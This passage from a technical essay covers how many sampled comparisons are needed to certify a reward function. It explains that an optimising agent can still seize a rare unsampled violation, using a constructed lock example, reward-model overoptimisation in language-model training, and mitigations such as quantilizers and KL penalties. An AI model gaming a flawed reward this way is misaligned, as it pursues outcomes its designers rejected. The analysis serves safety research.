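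For a reward program with 1,000 features and ten support constraints, the equation gives ε(10) = 1% at about 3,900 comparisons. This is the largest saving so far, and it requires no knowledge of the task. However, the method can't provide a sample size to start with. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) handles this by guessing the number of support constraints, drawing as many scenarios as the guess requires, counting the actual support constraints, and drawing a fresh set if the guess was wrong. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of the field, similarly suggests repeating with more scenarios until the resulting ε is small enough. A cautious designer would divide β among the rounds.

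The theorem assumes that the support constraints alone determine the solution. This assumption can fail for rewards when constraints are drawn repeatedly from a finite list. In the six-cell grid, 1,650 draws would contain many copies of each common comparison, and the number of support constraints could be zero even though those comparisons fix the reward. Campi and Garatti suggest that the heating argument from their earlier proof could remove the assumption, but they don't carry it out.

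### Using the size of the margin

Counting variables ignores how comfortably the sampled comparisons hold. Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, uses this information. His results rest on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random plus and minus signs. Let T be the length of the longest Δ, L the length of the longest allowed weight vector, and η a margin fixed in advance. If every sampled comparison holds by at least η, the following number of samples is enough:

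N ≥ (2TL/η + √(½ ln(1/β)))² / ε²

The number of features doesn't appear in this bound. The result covers every reward that reaches the margin on the sample, as the uniform theorem does, and it doesn't require convexity. However, ε here limits the probability that a reward reverses a new comparison, not the probability that it misses the margin.

However, the number of samples in Lauer's formula grows with the square of 1/ε. In his example, with TL/η = 2, ε = 3% and β = 0.001, his formula needs fewer samples than the classical formula with constant 2 once there are at least 573 variables. The crossover rises to about 720 variables if the classical formula uses the constant 1.58, and to more than 1,000 if the comparison is with the exact binomial sum. At ε = 1% and β = one in a million, Lauer's formula needs about 439,000 samples, so the classical formula with constant 1.58 needs fewer up to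 roughly 2,760 features.

A ratio of 2 is also optimistic, because it means the narrowest required lead is half the largest possible one. In the six-cell grid the ratio is about 19, and the margin formula would require 16 million comparisons, compared with 2,502 from the closed form.

A reward program already maximises the margin, so this theory suits it, with two adjustments. The first is to limit the sum of the absolute weights to 1, which keeps L at 1 and the program linear. If each weight can instead range from −1 to 1, the longest weight vector has length √d, and because the formula squares L, the number of samples again grows linearly with d. The second adjustment is needed because the solver finds η from the sample, whereas the formula needs it beforehand. Lauer proves a version for a margin chosen afterwards, which doubles the main term and adds a small one. He also proves a bound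 that scales almost like 1/ε, but its constants are so large that it helps mostly beyond 100,000 samples.

### Testing a finished reward

All of these methods use the same comparisons to choose the reward and to judge it. If the designer draws new comparisons after fixing the reward, the number of features stops mattering. A reward with a violation probability above ε passes N new comparisons with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, so it is enough to take

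N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

At ε = 1% and β = one in a million, the required number of samples is 1,375, whether the reward has ten features or a million. The number also stays the same if the designer dropped awkward comparisons, searched for failures, or wrote the weights by hand to find the reward.

But the test can only accept or reject a reward, so good candidates have to be produced some other way. Suppose a good reward needs the correct sign on each of 100 weights. A random guess has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of getting them all right, so testing random guesses until one passes is infeasible. The fitted comparisons direct the solver to a good candidate.

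A reward also needs a violation probability well below the accepted 1% to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5%, it has about one chance in a thousand of getting through 1,375 comparisons without a failure, and at 0.1% its chance is 25%. The designer can allow some failures by making the test longer. By the second formula of Alamo and colleagues, with the number of allowed failures in place of D − 1, a test that allows up to five failures in 3,057 comparisons gives the same guarantee, and a reward at 0.1% then passes about 91% of the time.

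If a reward fails, the designer can add the failed comparisons to the program, solve again, and test the new reward. Alamo and colleagues require a completely new test set each time and increase its size slowly, so that the total chance of a wrong acceptance stays below β. If the test allows no failures, the k-th set needs (1/ε) ln(π²k²/(6β)) comparisons, which is 1,432 for the first candidate and 1,892 for the tenth.

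When a reward depends on few comparisons, fitting on a moderate sample and then testing requires far fewer samples than the formula gives for 1,000 features. When the solution has close to d support constraints, testing doesn't reduce the number of samples, because the fitting sample has to be about as large as it would without the test to bring the violation probability below 1%. As with the scenario bound, passing the test is meaningful only if the margin is positive.

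New comparisons may also be scarce, for instance if a person has to judge each one, and a short test can prove little. In an example from *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (Shang and You, 2019), ten failures in 100 trials guarantee only that the violation probability is below 30.45%, at β = one in a million. The paper therefore combines the number of test failures with the number of support constraints in a single bound, which is never worse than the one from support constraints alone. In its case studies on controlling an aircraft's sideways motion, the bound depended mostly on the support count when the test was short and mostly on the test result when it was long.

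### How many features to use

More features let a reward express more tasks, but they weaken the guarantee at a fixed N. With N = 18,006 comparisons and β = 10⁻⁶, the closed form guarantees a violation level of at most 0.21% for 10 features, 1% for 100 and 8.9% for 1,000.

On the 128-by-128 grid, 12,311 comparisons are enough for ε = 1% with one feature for each of the 64 blocks. With one feature for each of the 16,384 cells, the formula gives about 2.6 million comparisons, more than 50 times the size of the whole fringe when the task has a single acceptable policy.

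A large feature set also makes a positive margin easier to get by accident. If N is no larger than d and the sampled Δ vectors are linearly independent, some choice of weights gives every sampled comparison the same positive lead, even if the designer decided by coin toss which policy in each pair was better. Too few features cause a margin of zero, but the designer can see that failure and respond by adding features and drawing a new sample.

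## Can sampling ever guarantee every constraint?

With enough samples, a designer can make the violation probability as small as she likes. But without further assumptions, random sampling can't guarantee that no comparison fails, or even that none fails by much.

De Farias and Van Roy illustrate the difficulty with a drawing of a region in the plane enclosed by many straight constraints. Each constraint cuts off a sliver that no other constraint excludes, so dropping any one of them enlarges the region. The feasible region of a reward program can have the same shape. Suppose the comparisons have Δ = (1, cos θ, sin θ) for 100 evenly spaced angles θ, and the first weight is fixed at 0.5. At η = 0, the other two weights must then lie in a 100-sided polygon drawn around a circle of radius 0.5. If the sample omits one comparison, the polygon extends to a new corner, and a reward at that corner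 satisfies 99 comparisons and reverses the hundredth. The designer therefore has to impose all 100 comparisons to guarantee that every reward in the region satisfies them all.

The solver's answer depends on only a few support constraints, but nobody knows which ones without checking the rest. Drawing at random until every constraint has appeared doesn't help either, because it takes longer than listing them all and so is impractical whenever listing is. For the fringe of 49,152 comparisons on the 128-by-128 grid, listing takes 49,152 steps, while it takes about 1.2 million uniform draws to be 99.9999% sure that every comparison has appeared.

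When the constraints form a continuous family, the solution to a sampled program can violate some of them with probability one, however large the sample. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) gives an example that amounts to maximising x subject to x ≤ v for every v between 0 and 1. The true answer is 0, but a sampled program returns the smallest v in the sample, which is above 0 with probability one if the sampling distribution P is continuous. That solution violates every constraint with a smaller v.

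These violations are small, though. With N uniform draws, the worst violation averages 1/(N + 1), and in the polygon the reversed comparison is wrong by only about 0.001. Bounding the size of the worst violation is therefore more realistic than guaranteeing that there are none. Such a bound still needs an assumption, because an omitted constraint can be violated by an arbitrarily large amount, as in the earlier example where one constraint in a million held x at 1 instead of 1,000.

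### From rare violations to small ones

The assumption has two parts. First, similar constraints are violated by similar amounts. Given some measure of distance between constraints, and for any solution the program allows, the shortfalls on any two constraints differ by at most L times the distance between them. This means the shortfall is Lipschitz continuous with constant L. Second, P covers every region, in the sense that the ball of radius r around any constraint (all constraints closer than r) has probability at least g(r) under P, where g is a known, strictly increasing function.

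Now let m be the worst shortfall of the solution. A constraint at distance r from the worst one falls short by at least m − L · r, so every constraint closer than m/L also fails. These constraints fill a ball, and the ball has probability at least g(m/L). A large violation therefore can't be rare:

violation probability ≥ g(m/L)

To keep the worst shortfall below a tolerance t, the designer runs the scenario theorem with the violation level

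ε = g(t/L)

If the violation probability is at most g(t/L), then g(m/L) ≤ g(t/L), so m ≤ t. The theorem's confidence parameter β still applies because the sample may be a bad one, but if the sample is good, no constraint fails by more than t.

In a 2012 paper, Kanamori and Takeda proved a bound on the worst violation for constraints indexed by points in a finite-dimensional space. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, who credit them with the idea, allow infinite-dimensional families, such as a constraint for each possible disturbance signal.

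If no comparison in a reward program misses the solver's margin η by more than the tolerance t, the better policy leads by at least η − t in every comparison. When η is larger than t, the reward therefore orders every comparison correctly, including the unsampled ones. The full program's margin also lies between η − t and η, so the missing constraints could lower it by at most t.

The bound can be very loose. One of the test problems of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues is to maximise x₁ + x₂ in the unit square, subject to x₁ cos v + x₂ sin v ≤ 1 for every angle v. Together these constraints describe a disc. With uniform sampling, g(r) = r/π and L = √2, so a solution with violation probability ε violates any constraint by at most √2 · π · ε. For 1,000 samples and β = 0.001, the scenario theorem gives ε = 0.92%, so the worst violation is at most 0.041. But by geometry, a point that breaks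 a fraction ε of the constraints lies at distance exactly 1/cos(πε) from the centre, so its worst violation is about 0.0004, a hundred times smaller. The general bound has to cover cases where the violation falls from its peak as steeply as L permits, so that even a large violation breaks few constraints. In the disc problem the violation falls slowly near its peak, and a point with a worst violation of 0.041 would break far more than 0.92% of the constraints.

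### Inferring a cost in continuous spaces

Kamoutsi and colleagues apply this argument to inverse reinforcement learning. Their program has two unknown functions. The cost c(s, a) is a weighted sum of n_c known functions, and the value function u(s) is a weighted sum of n_u others. The constraints use the same slack as in the approximate linear program, except that the cost is now unknown too:

slack(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[u(s′)] − u(s)

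The inverse program, with q for its error, is

minimise q

subject to total discounted slack over the expert's visits ≤ q,

slack(s, a) ≥ −q for every state s and action a,

integral of the slack over all states and actions = 1,

sum of absolute weights ≤ θ for c, and likewise for u, with q ≥ 0.

The first two constraints measure how far the expert is from optimal. As in the approximate linear program, the total discounted slack over a policy's visits equals its expected cost minus the average of u at the start. The first constraint therefore puts the expert's cost at most q above that average. The discounted visits of a policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), so by the second constraint no policy can cost less than the average minus q/(1 − γ). Adding the two gaps gives

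expert's cost − lowest possible cost ≤ q · (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

At q = 0 the expert is exactly optimal. The factor is 11 at γ = 0.9 and 101 at γ = 0.99, so even a small q can allow a sizeable gap when γ is close to 1.

The integral constraint excludes constant costs from the exact solutions and also sets the scale of q. On a state-action space of volume 1, a constant cost can have a slack of 1 everywhere. At γ = 0.9, its total slack over the expert's visits is 10, so q = 10 is achievable. A constant cost makes every policy equally good, so an error near 10 is uninformative.

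The sampled program imposes the second line only at N randomly drawn state-action pairs and keeps every other line unchanged. It has n_c + n_u + 1 variables. In the main theorem of Kamoutsi and colleagues, N comes from the binomial sum for that number of variables, with violation level g(t/L). Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the slack is at least −(q + t) everywhere, where q is the solver's reported error, and the expert is within (q + t)(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal for the inferred cost.

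This result covers every state and action, unlike a bound on the violation probability. The dynamics and the known functions must be smooth, but the expert's policy need not be, because it enters only through the first constraint, which the program always imposes. Kamoutsi and colleagues also bound the error in advance by how well the chosen functions can represent some true cost and its value function. If both are exact combinations of those functions, and θ is large enough to allow them, the best error is zero. A large q suggests that the designer needs more functions.

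The result does not establish that the inferred cost is the expert's real one. Kamoutsi and colleagues show that a policy optimal for the inferred cost performs nearly as well as the expert under some cost that makes the expert optimal. This adds little, because the cost they use in the proof has zero slack everywhere, so all policies have the same expected cost under it.

### Features and dimension

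The number of features enters the sample size twice. It first enters through the variable count, as in any scenario program. It enters again through L, for which Kamoutsi and colleagues use

L = θ√n_c · L_c + θ√n_u · L_u (1 + L_P)

Here L_c and L_u are Lipschitz constants of the known functions, and L_P measures how quickly the transition probabilities change with the state and action. If both sets of functions grow together, L grows with the square root of their number. With one state dimension and one action dimension, g(r) shrinks like r², so the violation level is inversely proportional to the number of functions. Once there are many functions, doubling their number multiplies the sample size by about four, or by about eight with two state dimensions and two action dimensions.

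The square roots are avoidable because they come from a step in the proof that bounds the Euclidean length of the weight vectors, whereas the program sets a tighter limit by bounding the sum of the absolute weights. With that limit, a weighted sum of functions with constant L_c changes by at most θ · L_c per unit of distance, however many functions there are. L can then be θ(L_c + L_u + L_u · L_P), and the number of features matters only because it affects the number of variables. A reward program that bounds each weight separately between −1 and 1 cannot use this value of L, because its absolute weights can add up to d.

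The dimension of the state-action space has a much larger effect. Suppose that states and actions fill unit cubes, P is uniform, L = 10, t = 0.1, β is one in a million, and the program has 13 variables. The radius t/L is then 0.01. Kamoutsi and colleagues measure distance by adding the distance between the states to the distance between the actions. The ball with the lowest probability sits in a corner of the space, where most of it is cut off. With one state dimension and one action dimension, the remaining piece is a triangle of area r²/2, which gives ε = 0.00005. With two of each, its volume is π²r⁴/96, or about one in a billion. The closed form for the scenario theorem then gives these sample sizes:

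| State and action dimensions | Violation level needed | Samples at t = 0.1 | Samples at t = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 817,000 | 3.3 million |
| 2 and 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 40 billion | 640 billion |
| 3 and 3 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |

With the same 13 variables, an ordinary violation level of 1% would require only about 4,100 samples in any dimension. The additional samples are needed to cover every constraint. Kamoutsi and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth in the number of samples and recommend the method for small to medium-sized problems.

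### A control experiment

Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the sampled program on a problem with one state dimension and one action dimension, both running from −10 to 10. At each step the state is multiplied by −1.5, the action is added, and random noise disturbs the result. The true cost is the square of the state plus the square of the action, with γ = 0.99. The program used three functions for the value function and nine for the cost, which were products of powers of the state and action up to the second. For each sample size, they drew state-action pairs uniformly and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

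Larger samples raised the share of runs in which the inferred cost met the required accuracy, as the theorem predicts. But success rates were high with far fewer samples than the theorem requires, a gap the paper describes as significant.

One of the nine cost functions, the squared state times the squared action, changes by as much as 2,000 per unit of distance near the corners. The proof requires θ to be more than 0.25 here, so the cost functions alone make L at least 0.25 × 3 × 2,000 = 1,500. By a rough calculation, the theorem then requires about 7 trillion samples for a tolerance of 0.1 and β of one in a million. The experiments ran on a single 16-core workstation, which couldn't have solved even one program of that size. Even 0.1 is a coarse tolerance here, because the space has area 400, so a constant cost needs a slack of only 0.0025, and it reaches an error of 0.25.

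Kamoutsi and colleagues also compared the expert's expected cost with the lowest possible cost, and found that the difference shrank as the sample grew. To save computation, they used the average of the 1,000 inferred costs instead of testing each one. Averaging smooths out unlucky samples, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a designer with a single sample would get.

The experiment supports the theory's predicted trend more than its numbers. A designer with a few thousand samples may well get a good cost function, but can't use the theorem to confirm that it is good.

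### Choosing the points instead of drawing them

If a designer knows L and can choose where to impose constraints, she can do better with a regular grid. In the example with one state dimension and one action dimension, a grid of 100 by 100 points puts every state-action pair within 0.01 of a grid point, so no constraint fails by more than 0.1. That takes 10,000 constraints instead of 817,000. With two dimensions of each, about 407 million grid points replace 40 billion random ones. The number of variables doesn't matter, and there is no β because nothing is random. Petrik and colleagues' bound on violations, which assumed a sampled state near every state, works the same way.

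*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) uses a grid of states for inverse reinforcement learning with a finite set of actions. It begins with states between −1 and 1 and an expert who always takes the same action. The unknown reward is a weighted sum of functions such as sines and cosines. The program minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values while requiring the expert's action to have an advantage of at least 1 over every other action at each grid state.

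The advantage also stays positive between the grid states if the grid is fine enough. Every state is within distance c of a grid state, and when the absolute weights add up to 1, the advantage changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. Some reward with such weights gives the expert's action an advantage of at least m in every state. Dividing that reward by m raises its smallest advantage to at least 1, so it satisfies the program's constraints, and the absolute weights of the program's solution add up to at most 1/m. The solution's advantage therefore changes by at most ρ/m per unit of distance. Since it is at least 1 at every grid state, it is at least 1 − cρ/m in every state, which is positive if c < m/ρ.

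In one experiment with three actions, m was about 0.038 and c was 0.05. These values require 40 grid states and only 80 constraints, and the argument covers every state only if ρ is below about 0.75.

Dexter and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from sampled transitions, and these samples are the only source of chance in their guarantee. If k functions represent the transitions well enough, the number of samples needed grows roughly with k² and with 1/(m − cρ)². Their experiments on randomly generated problems fit the predicted dependence on k, and the failure rate fell exponentially as the sample grew.

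Their guarantee is exact because the actions are discrete. The expert's action can beat each alternative by a fixed margin that covers the error between grid points. With continuous actions, an alternative can be arbitrarily close to the expert's action and almost equally good, so no fixed margin is possible. This is why Kamoutsi and colleagues get a nearly optimal expert instead of a strictly optimal one.

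The number of grid points also grows exponentially with dimension, and Dexter and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable in general. If each of d coordinates can take |S| values and the transitions are arbitrary, the problem is as hard as one with |S| to the power d unrelated states. They avoid this growth by assuming the state splits into parts that move independently under every action. The designer can then solve a small problem for each part and add up the rewards. For a six-dimensional state made of three independent pairs of coordinates, a grid with 100 points per coordinate needs 3 × 10,000 states instead of 10¹².

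Lipschitz arguments are still widely used to verify control systems. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that prove properties such as safety from data about a system whose equations are unknown. A typical method looks for a barrier certificate, a function that satisfies certain inequalities in every state and has a level that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. Engineers impose these inequalities at sampled states, solve the program, and check the margin by which the solution satisfies them. If the margin is at least the Lipschitz constant L times the distance from any state to its nearest sample, the inequalities hold in every state. When the samples are random, the guarantee no longer includes a violation level but still includes a confidence parameter.

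Samari and colleagues recommend both kinds of sampling mainly for simulators, because both require many separate runs, which are slow and costly on a real system. They add that a grid typically needs even more samples than random sampling, and that its size grows exponentially with dimension. They contrast both approaches with methods that use known structure. For a linear system with n state variables and m inputs, for example, a single recorded run of as few as n + m steps can describe the dynamics exactly if the data are noise-free and varied enough.

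### Why policies are different

The Lipschitz argument gives no useful guarantee when each constraint compares two deterministic policies in a process with finitely many states, as in the program of Abel and colleagues. The following reasons are derived here. The argument needs a distance under which nearby comparisons have similar leads and every ball has a reasonable probability. Each of the obvious distances satisfies only one of these conditions.

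One option is to count the states in which two policies act differently. In the six-cell grid, the policy that takes the detour begins by moving down. If only that move is changed to left, the agent bumps into the wall forever, and its discounted visits to white cells rise from 4.1 to 10. In a larger process, one action at a fork can decide whether the agent receives +1 or −1 at every later step, a difference of 18 at γ = 0.9. Changing the action in one state can therefore change the lead by at least 18, so L is at least 18. For a tolerance of 0.1, the ball's radius is then less than one state, so the ball contains only the policy at its centre. On the 128-by-128 grid, uniform sampling picks that policy with probability 1 in 4^16,384, so the formula would require more samples than there are policies.

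The other option is to measure the distance between the Δ vectors. Similar vectors always give similar leads because the weights are bounded. But nothing ensures that each vector has neighbours that P is likely to draw. In the six-cell grid, the bump has Δ = (−0.590, 0), and the closest of the other two comparisons has Δ = (0.729, −0.729). A ball of radius 1 around the bump's vector contains only the bump, so the ball's probability is the probability that P gives the bump. If that probability is 0.05%, the designer needs a violation level below 0.05% to rule out missing the bump, and she can't know this without already knowing about the bump.

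Policies that choose actions at random would restore continuity, because a small change in the action probabilities changes the return only slightly. But such a policy has three free probabilities in each of the 16,384 states, or 49,152 in total, so the number of samples would grow like (1/r)^49,152.

The relevant dimension is that of the constraint family, which can be small even when the objects being compared are complicated. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues designed a filter to detect a cyber intrusion in a power network despite unknown changes in load. Each load change is a curve over four seconds, but they generated all the curves from a single parameter between 0 and 1. With L = 0.02, 55 design variables and β = 1%, they needed only 22,618 samples for a tolerance of 0.0005.

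Some reward programs have a family like this too. Suppose the designer wants one fixed policy to beat another at every slip probability from 0 to 35%, which gives one comparison for each value in a one-dimensional range. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, each return lies between −10 and 10. Raising the slip probability by p changes the expected return after any one step by at most 20p. Discounted and summed over all steps, these changes total at most 180p for each policy, so L is at most 360 for the difference between their returns. For a tolerance of 0.1, the designer needs 630 evenly spaced slip probabilities, however many states the process has. If the margin is above 0.1 at all 630, the first policy beats the second at every slip probability in the range.

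## Why can a rarely violated constraint decide what the agent does?

For comparisons between policies, no sample of practical size rules out every violation, so a designer with a certified reward must allow for a few violated constraints. The violation level ε limits how often a random comparison fails. It doesn't determine whether any comparison fails, how badly it fails, or whether an agent trained on the reward will find the failure. An agent doesn't draw its policy at random from P, so it can end up with a failure that the designer would almost never have drawn.

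### The optimum can lie among the policies the sample missed

In the strict reading of a task, all acceptable policies tie at some value v. If the reward puts even one unacceptable policy above v, no acceptable policy is optimal. An agent that maximises the reward exactly is then certain to choose an unacceptable policy, even if the failed comparison had a probability of one in a billion under P.

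The solver required every unacceptable policy in the sample to be worth at most v − η. The policy this agent chooses is worth more than v, so the sample can't have contained it. Maximising the reward therefore amounts to searching the policies that the sample left out.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also describes the agent's task as a linear program. The occupancy measures of all policies, including randomised ones, form a convex polytope whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a linear function on this polytope, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. Reward synthesis compares a few thousand corners to choose a reward, which defines a direction. The agent then searches all the corners for the one furthest in that direction.

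An agent that maximises reward exactly will choose an unacceptable policy over the acceptable ones whether its lead in reward is 0.001 or 80. A learner with noisy estimates may not detect a lead of 0.001, in which case chance decides which policy it settles on. The size of the lead is also a poor guide to harm, because it measures computed reward, and the task description only ranks policies without specifying how harmful each one is.

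The looser reading is more forgiving because acceptable policies may differ in value. Abel and colleagues give a task that only this reading can express. It uses the two-state environment of the XOR task, accepts policies 11, 12 and 21, and rejects only 22. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for action 1 on the left and 0.5 for action 2 on the right. At γ = 0.9, policy 22 has value 2.37 and policy 21 has value 0, so the reward wrongly ranks 22 above 21. But the optimal policy is still an acceptable one, policy 12, with value 7.63. An unacceptable policy can be optimal only if it beats the best acceptable policy, and then its comparisons with all the acceptable policies fail.

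When the constraints express a partial order over policies, ranking two bad policies in the wrong order does not change which policy is optimal. When the constraints compare trajectories, overvaluing a trajectory matters only if some policy can make it likely. In a random environment, the trajectory may depend on chance events that no policy can influence.

### A lock with twenty digits

This constructed example has two features. In the start state, the agent can exit, press 0 or press 1. Exiting, which is the acceptable policy, ends the run and collects feature 1 once. Pressing a digit starts a 20-digit code. A wrong digit leads to a dead end where the agent collects nothing. The right code opens the lock, and the agent then collects features 1 and 2 at every step from step 20 on. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 0.99²⁰/0.01, or about 81.8 units of each feature.

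A policy that presses a digit first also includes a digit for each later position, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such policies. Policies that exit never use their later digits, so they count here as one. Restricting the list to the fringe doesn't shorten it, because each code is one change away from an exiting policy with the same later digits.

| Policy | Feature expectation | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
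| exit | (1, 0) | |
| any wrong code | (0, 0) | w₁ ≥ η |
| the right code | (81.8, 81.8) | −80.8w₁ − 81.8w₂ ≥ η |

With weights between −1 and 1, the full program returns w = (1, −1) and a margin of 1. The two features cancel inside the lock, so opening it earns nothing and exiting earns 1.

Now let P be uniform over the codes. The program has three variables, so about 2,500 draws are enough to guarantee ε = 1% at β = one in a million. The chance that those draws include the right code is about 0.24%. If they don't, every sampled constraint is w₁ ≥ η, which leaves w₂ free. The tie-breaking rule then picks the shortest weight vector, w = (1, 0), which makes opening the lock worth 81.8 and exiting worth 1.

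The certificate is correct, since the reward's violation probability is one in 1,048,576, about ten thousand times smaller than the 1% the designer asked for. This reward would pass a fresh test of 1,375 comparisons 99.87% of the time. The designer can't detect the missing constraint from the margin either, because the margin is 1 with or without it.

The tie-breaking rule doesn't cause this result. Opening the lock beats exiting whenever w₂ is above about −0.988, which is true for 99.4% of the values the sample allows. A careful designer might notice that no sampled comparison involves feature 2, but a small change to the example removes this clue. If half the wrong codes collect 0.1 of feature 2 and the other half collect −0.1, any sample with both kinds gives w = (1, 0) as the only solution, and the lock is still worth 81.8.

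To rule out the violation by certification, the designer needs ε below 2⁻²⁰. The closed-form sample size is then about 26 million draws, 25 times as many as it takes to list every code. A longer lock makes the problem worse, because ten more digits make the right code 1,024 times rarer but reduce the prize only from 81.8 to 74.

### One missing fringe constraint

A designer might sample constraints from the fringe, but the fringe argument holds only if the sample includes every fringe constraint. A short corridor example, also derived here, shows what happens when one is missing.

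The corridor has two cells, and the agent starts in either with equal probability. In each cell it can go home, which ends the run and collects feature 1 once, or move forward. Moving forward from the first cell leads to the second. Moving forward from the second leads to a room where the agent collects features 1 and 2 at every later step. The only acceptable policy goes home from both cells. Two policies differ from it in one cell and form the fringe. The policy that moves forward from both cells lies beyond the fringe. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

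| First cell, second cell | Feature expectation | Value with the whole fringe, w = (1, −0.9) | Value without the third row's constraint, w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| home, home | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| forward, home | (0.95, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| home, forward | (5, 4.5) | 0.95 | 5 |
| forward, forward | (8.55, 8.55) | 0.86 | 8.55 |

With every fringe constraint included, the last policy is not optimal, even though neither program has a constraint on it. Without the constraint on "home, forward", the agent can raise its value by leaving the acceptable set. Changing the second cell raises the value from 1 to 5, and changing the first cell as well raises it to 8.55, so the agent ends up with the last policy.

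In a longer corridor, with 100 cells and γ = 0.99, the fringe has 100 members, and a reward computed without the last cell's constraint violates only that one. But under that reward, every policy that moves forward from the last cell beats the acceptable policy. Half of all policies move forward there, so the violation probability is 1% over the fringe but about 50% over all unacceptable policies. A bound on one therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

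How often the sample leaves such a gap depends on P and N. On the 128-by-128 grid with one acceptable policy, the 12,311 uniform draws that certify ε = 1% have about a 78% chance of missing any given member of the fringe.

### Average error and the worst overestimate

The lock reward is very close on average to the full program's reward, w = (1, −1). The two give every policy the same value except the one with the right code, which the lock reward overvalues by 81.8. Averaged over P, that error is 0.00008. The agent still chooses that policy and suffers the largest possible loss, because under the full reward exiting is worth 1 and every other policy is worth 0.

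Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general bound that explains this. Let f be the true objective, f̂ the proxy that someone maximises instead, and x\* the best choice under f. The regret is the amount of f lost by taking the proxy's favourite. A simple consequence of their theorem is

regret ≤ [f(x\*) − f̂(x\*)] + the largest value of f̂(x) − f(x) over all x

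The first term depends on the proxy's error at one good choice. The second depends on the proxy's largest overestimate for any choice, so a single bad value can make it large. Underestimates of other choices don't increase either term. In the lock example, the first term is 0 and the second is 81.8. The full theorem replaces f̂(x\*) with the proxy's highest value, which gives a bound of 1 − 81.8 + 81.8 = 1, exactly the regret.

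Buckman and colleagues study agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, but their theorem holds for any proxy. They conclude that plain maximisation has a good guarantee only if the data are enough to estimate the value of every policy accurately. They also argue that the worst case is realistic. Most tasks have a huge number of bad policies and few good ones, so when many values are uncertain, the policy whose value is most overestimated is probably a bad one.

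The same problem arises when developers train language models on a reward model fitted to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from 2026, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the observed comparisons and still be a poor target for optimisation. Training shifts the language model's answers towards outputs that were rare or absent in the data, and concentrates them on the ones that the reward model scores far too high.

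### How hard the agent has to search

A rare violation can be easy to find. Trying random codes takes about 727,000 attempts for an even chance of opening the lock. A planner that knows the transition probabilities works backwards from the last digit and finds the code after considering 41 actions. Learners fall somewhere in between. Q-learning with random exploration might never open this lock, because no reward arrives until all 20 digits are right. If each correct digit earned a small reward, the same learner could find the code one digit at a time.

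The designer can't count on such obstacles, since they depend on the learner and the environment rather than on ε. With the same reward, a better learner or a longer training run can make a previously harmless violation determine the agent's policy.

The simplest example of the effect of search is best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the chosen answer scores at least as high as a newly drawn one with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99% for n = 99. But for a reward model of fixed average error, the regret can grow roughly with the square root of n. Drawing four times as many answers can therefore double the regret while the score keeps improving.

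An agent can also perform poorly when the reward satisfies every constraint, because a reward program constrains only how outputs are ranked. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes two harmful errors in rewards for policy-gradient learning, which gradually shifts a policy towards outputs that score above its current average. The first is the error described above, in which a bad output scores higher than the best one. In the second, a bad output gets a middling score. If that output starts out more likely than the best one, the learner can stall near it for a long time, even though the reward ranks the two correctly.

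### Agents that stay close to known behaviour

The strongest reply to this argument is that practical agents rarely maximise a reward without restraint. Many start from a base policy, such as one that imitates human behaviour, and are penalised for departing from it. If the base policy rarely produces the behaviour that the sample missed, a restrained agent may rarely produce it either. How well this works depends on the form of the restraint.

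A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the base policy's behaviour by reward and then picks at random from the top fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates its main property, which is that it chooses any option at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If the designer also drew the unacceptable policies from that distribution, a violation level of ε limits the agent's chance of picking a violating policy to ε/q.

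Using P as the quantilizer's base would be useless in the lock example, because P contains only unacceptable policies. Constraint sampling needs these bad policies for comparison, but a quantilizer needs a base that often behaves well. If the base policy instead exits half the time and otherwise presses random digits, it opens the lock about once in two million runs.

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the agent maximises its return minus λ times this divergence. The best such agent takes each route with probability proportional to the base probability times exp(return/λ). Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a different penalty, based on the χ² divergence between occupancy measures:

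return − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the computed reward under the base policy, and r is that reward's correlation with the true reward. The next table, derived from these definitions, shows the results of applying each method to the lock with the reward w = (1, 0) when the true reward is w = (1, −1).

| Agent | Exits | Enters a wrong code | Opens the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
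| Base policy | 50% | 50% | 0.00005% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 99.9995% | 0% | 0.0005% |
| Quantilizer, q = one in a million | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| KL penalty, λ = 10 | 52.4% | 47.4% | 0.2% |
| KL penalty, λ = 5 | 8.5% | 7.0% | 84.5% |
| χ² penalty, true r | 99.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| χ² penalty, r taken to be 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

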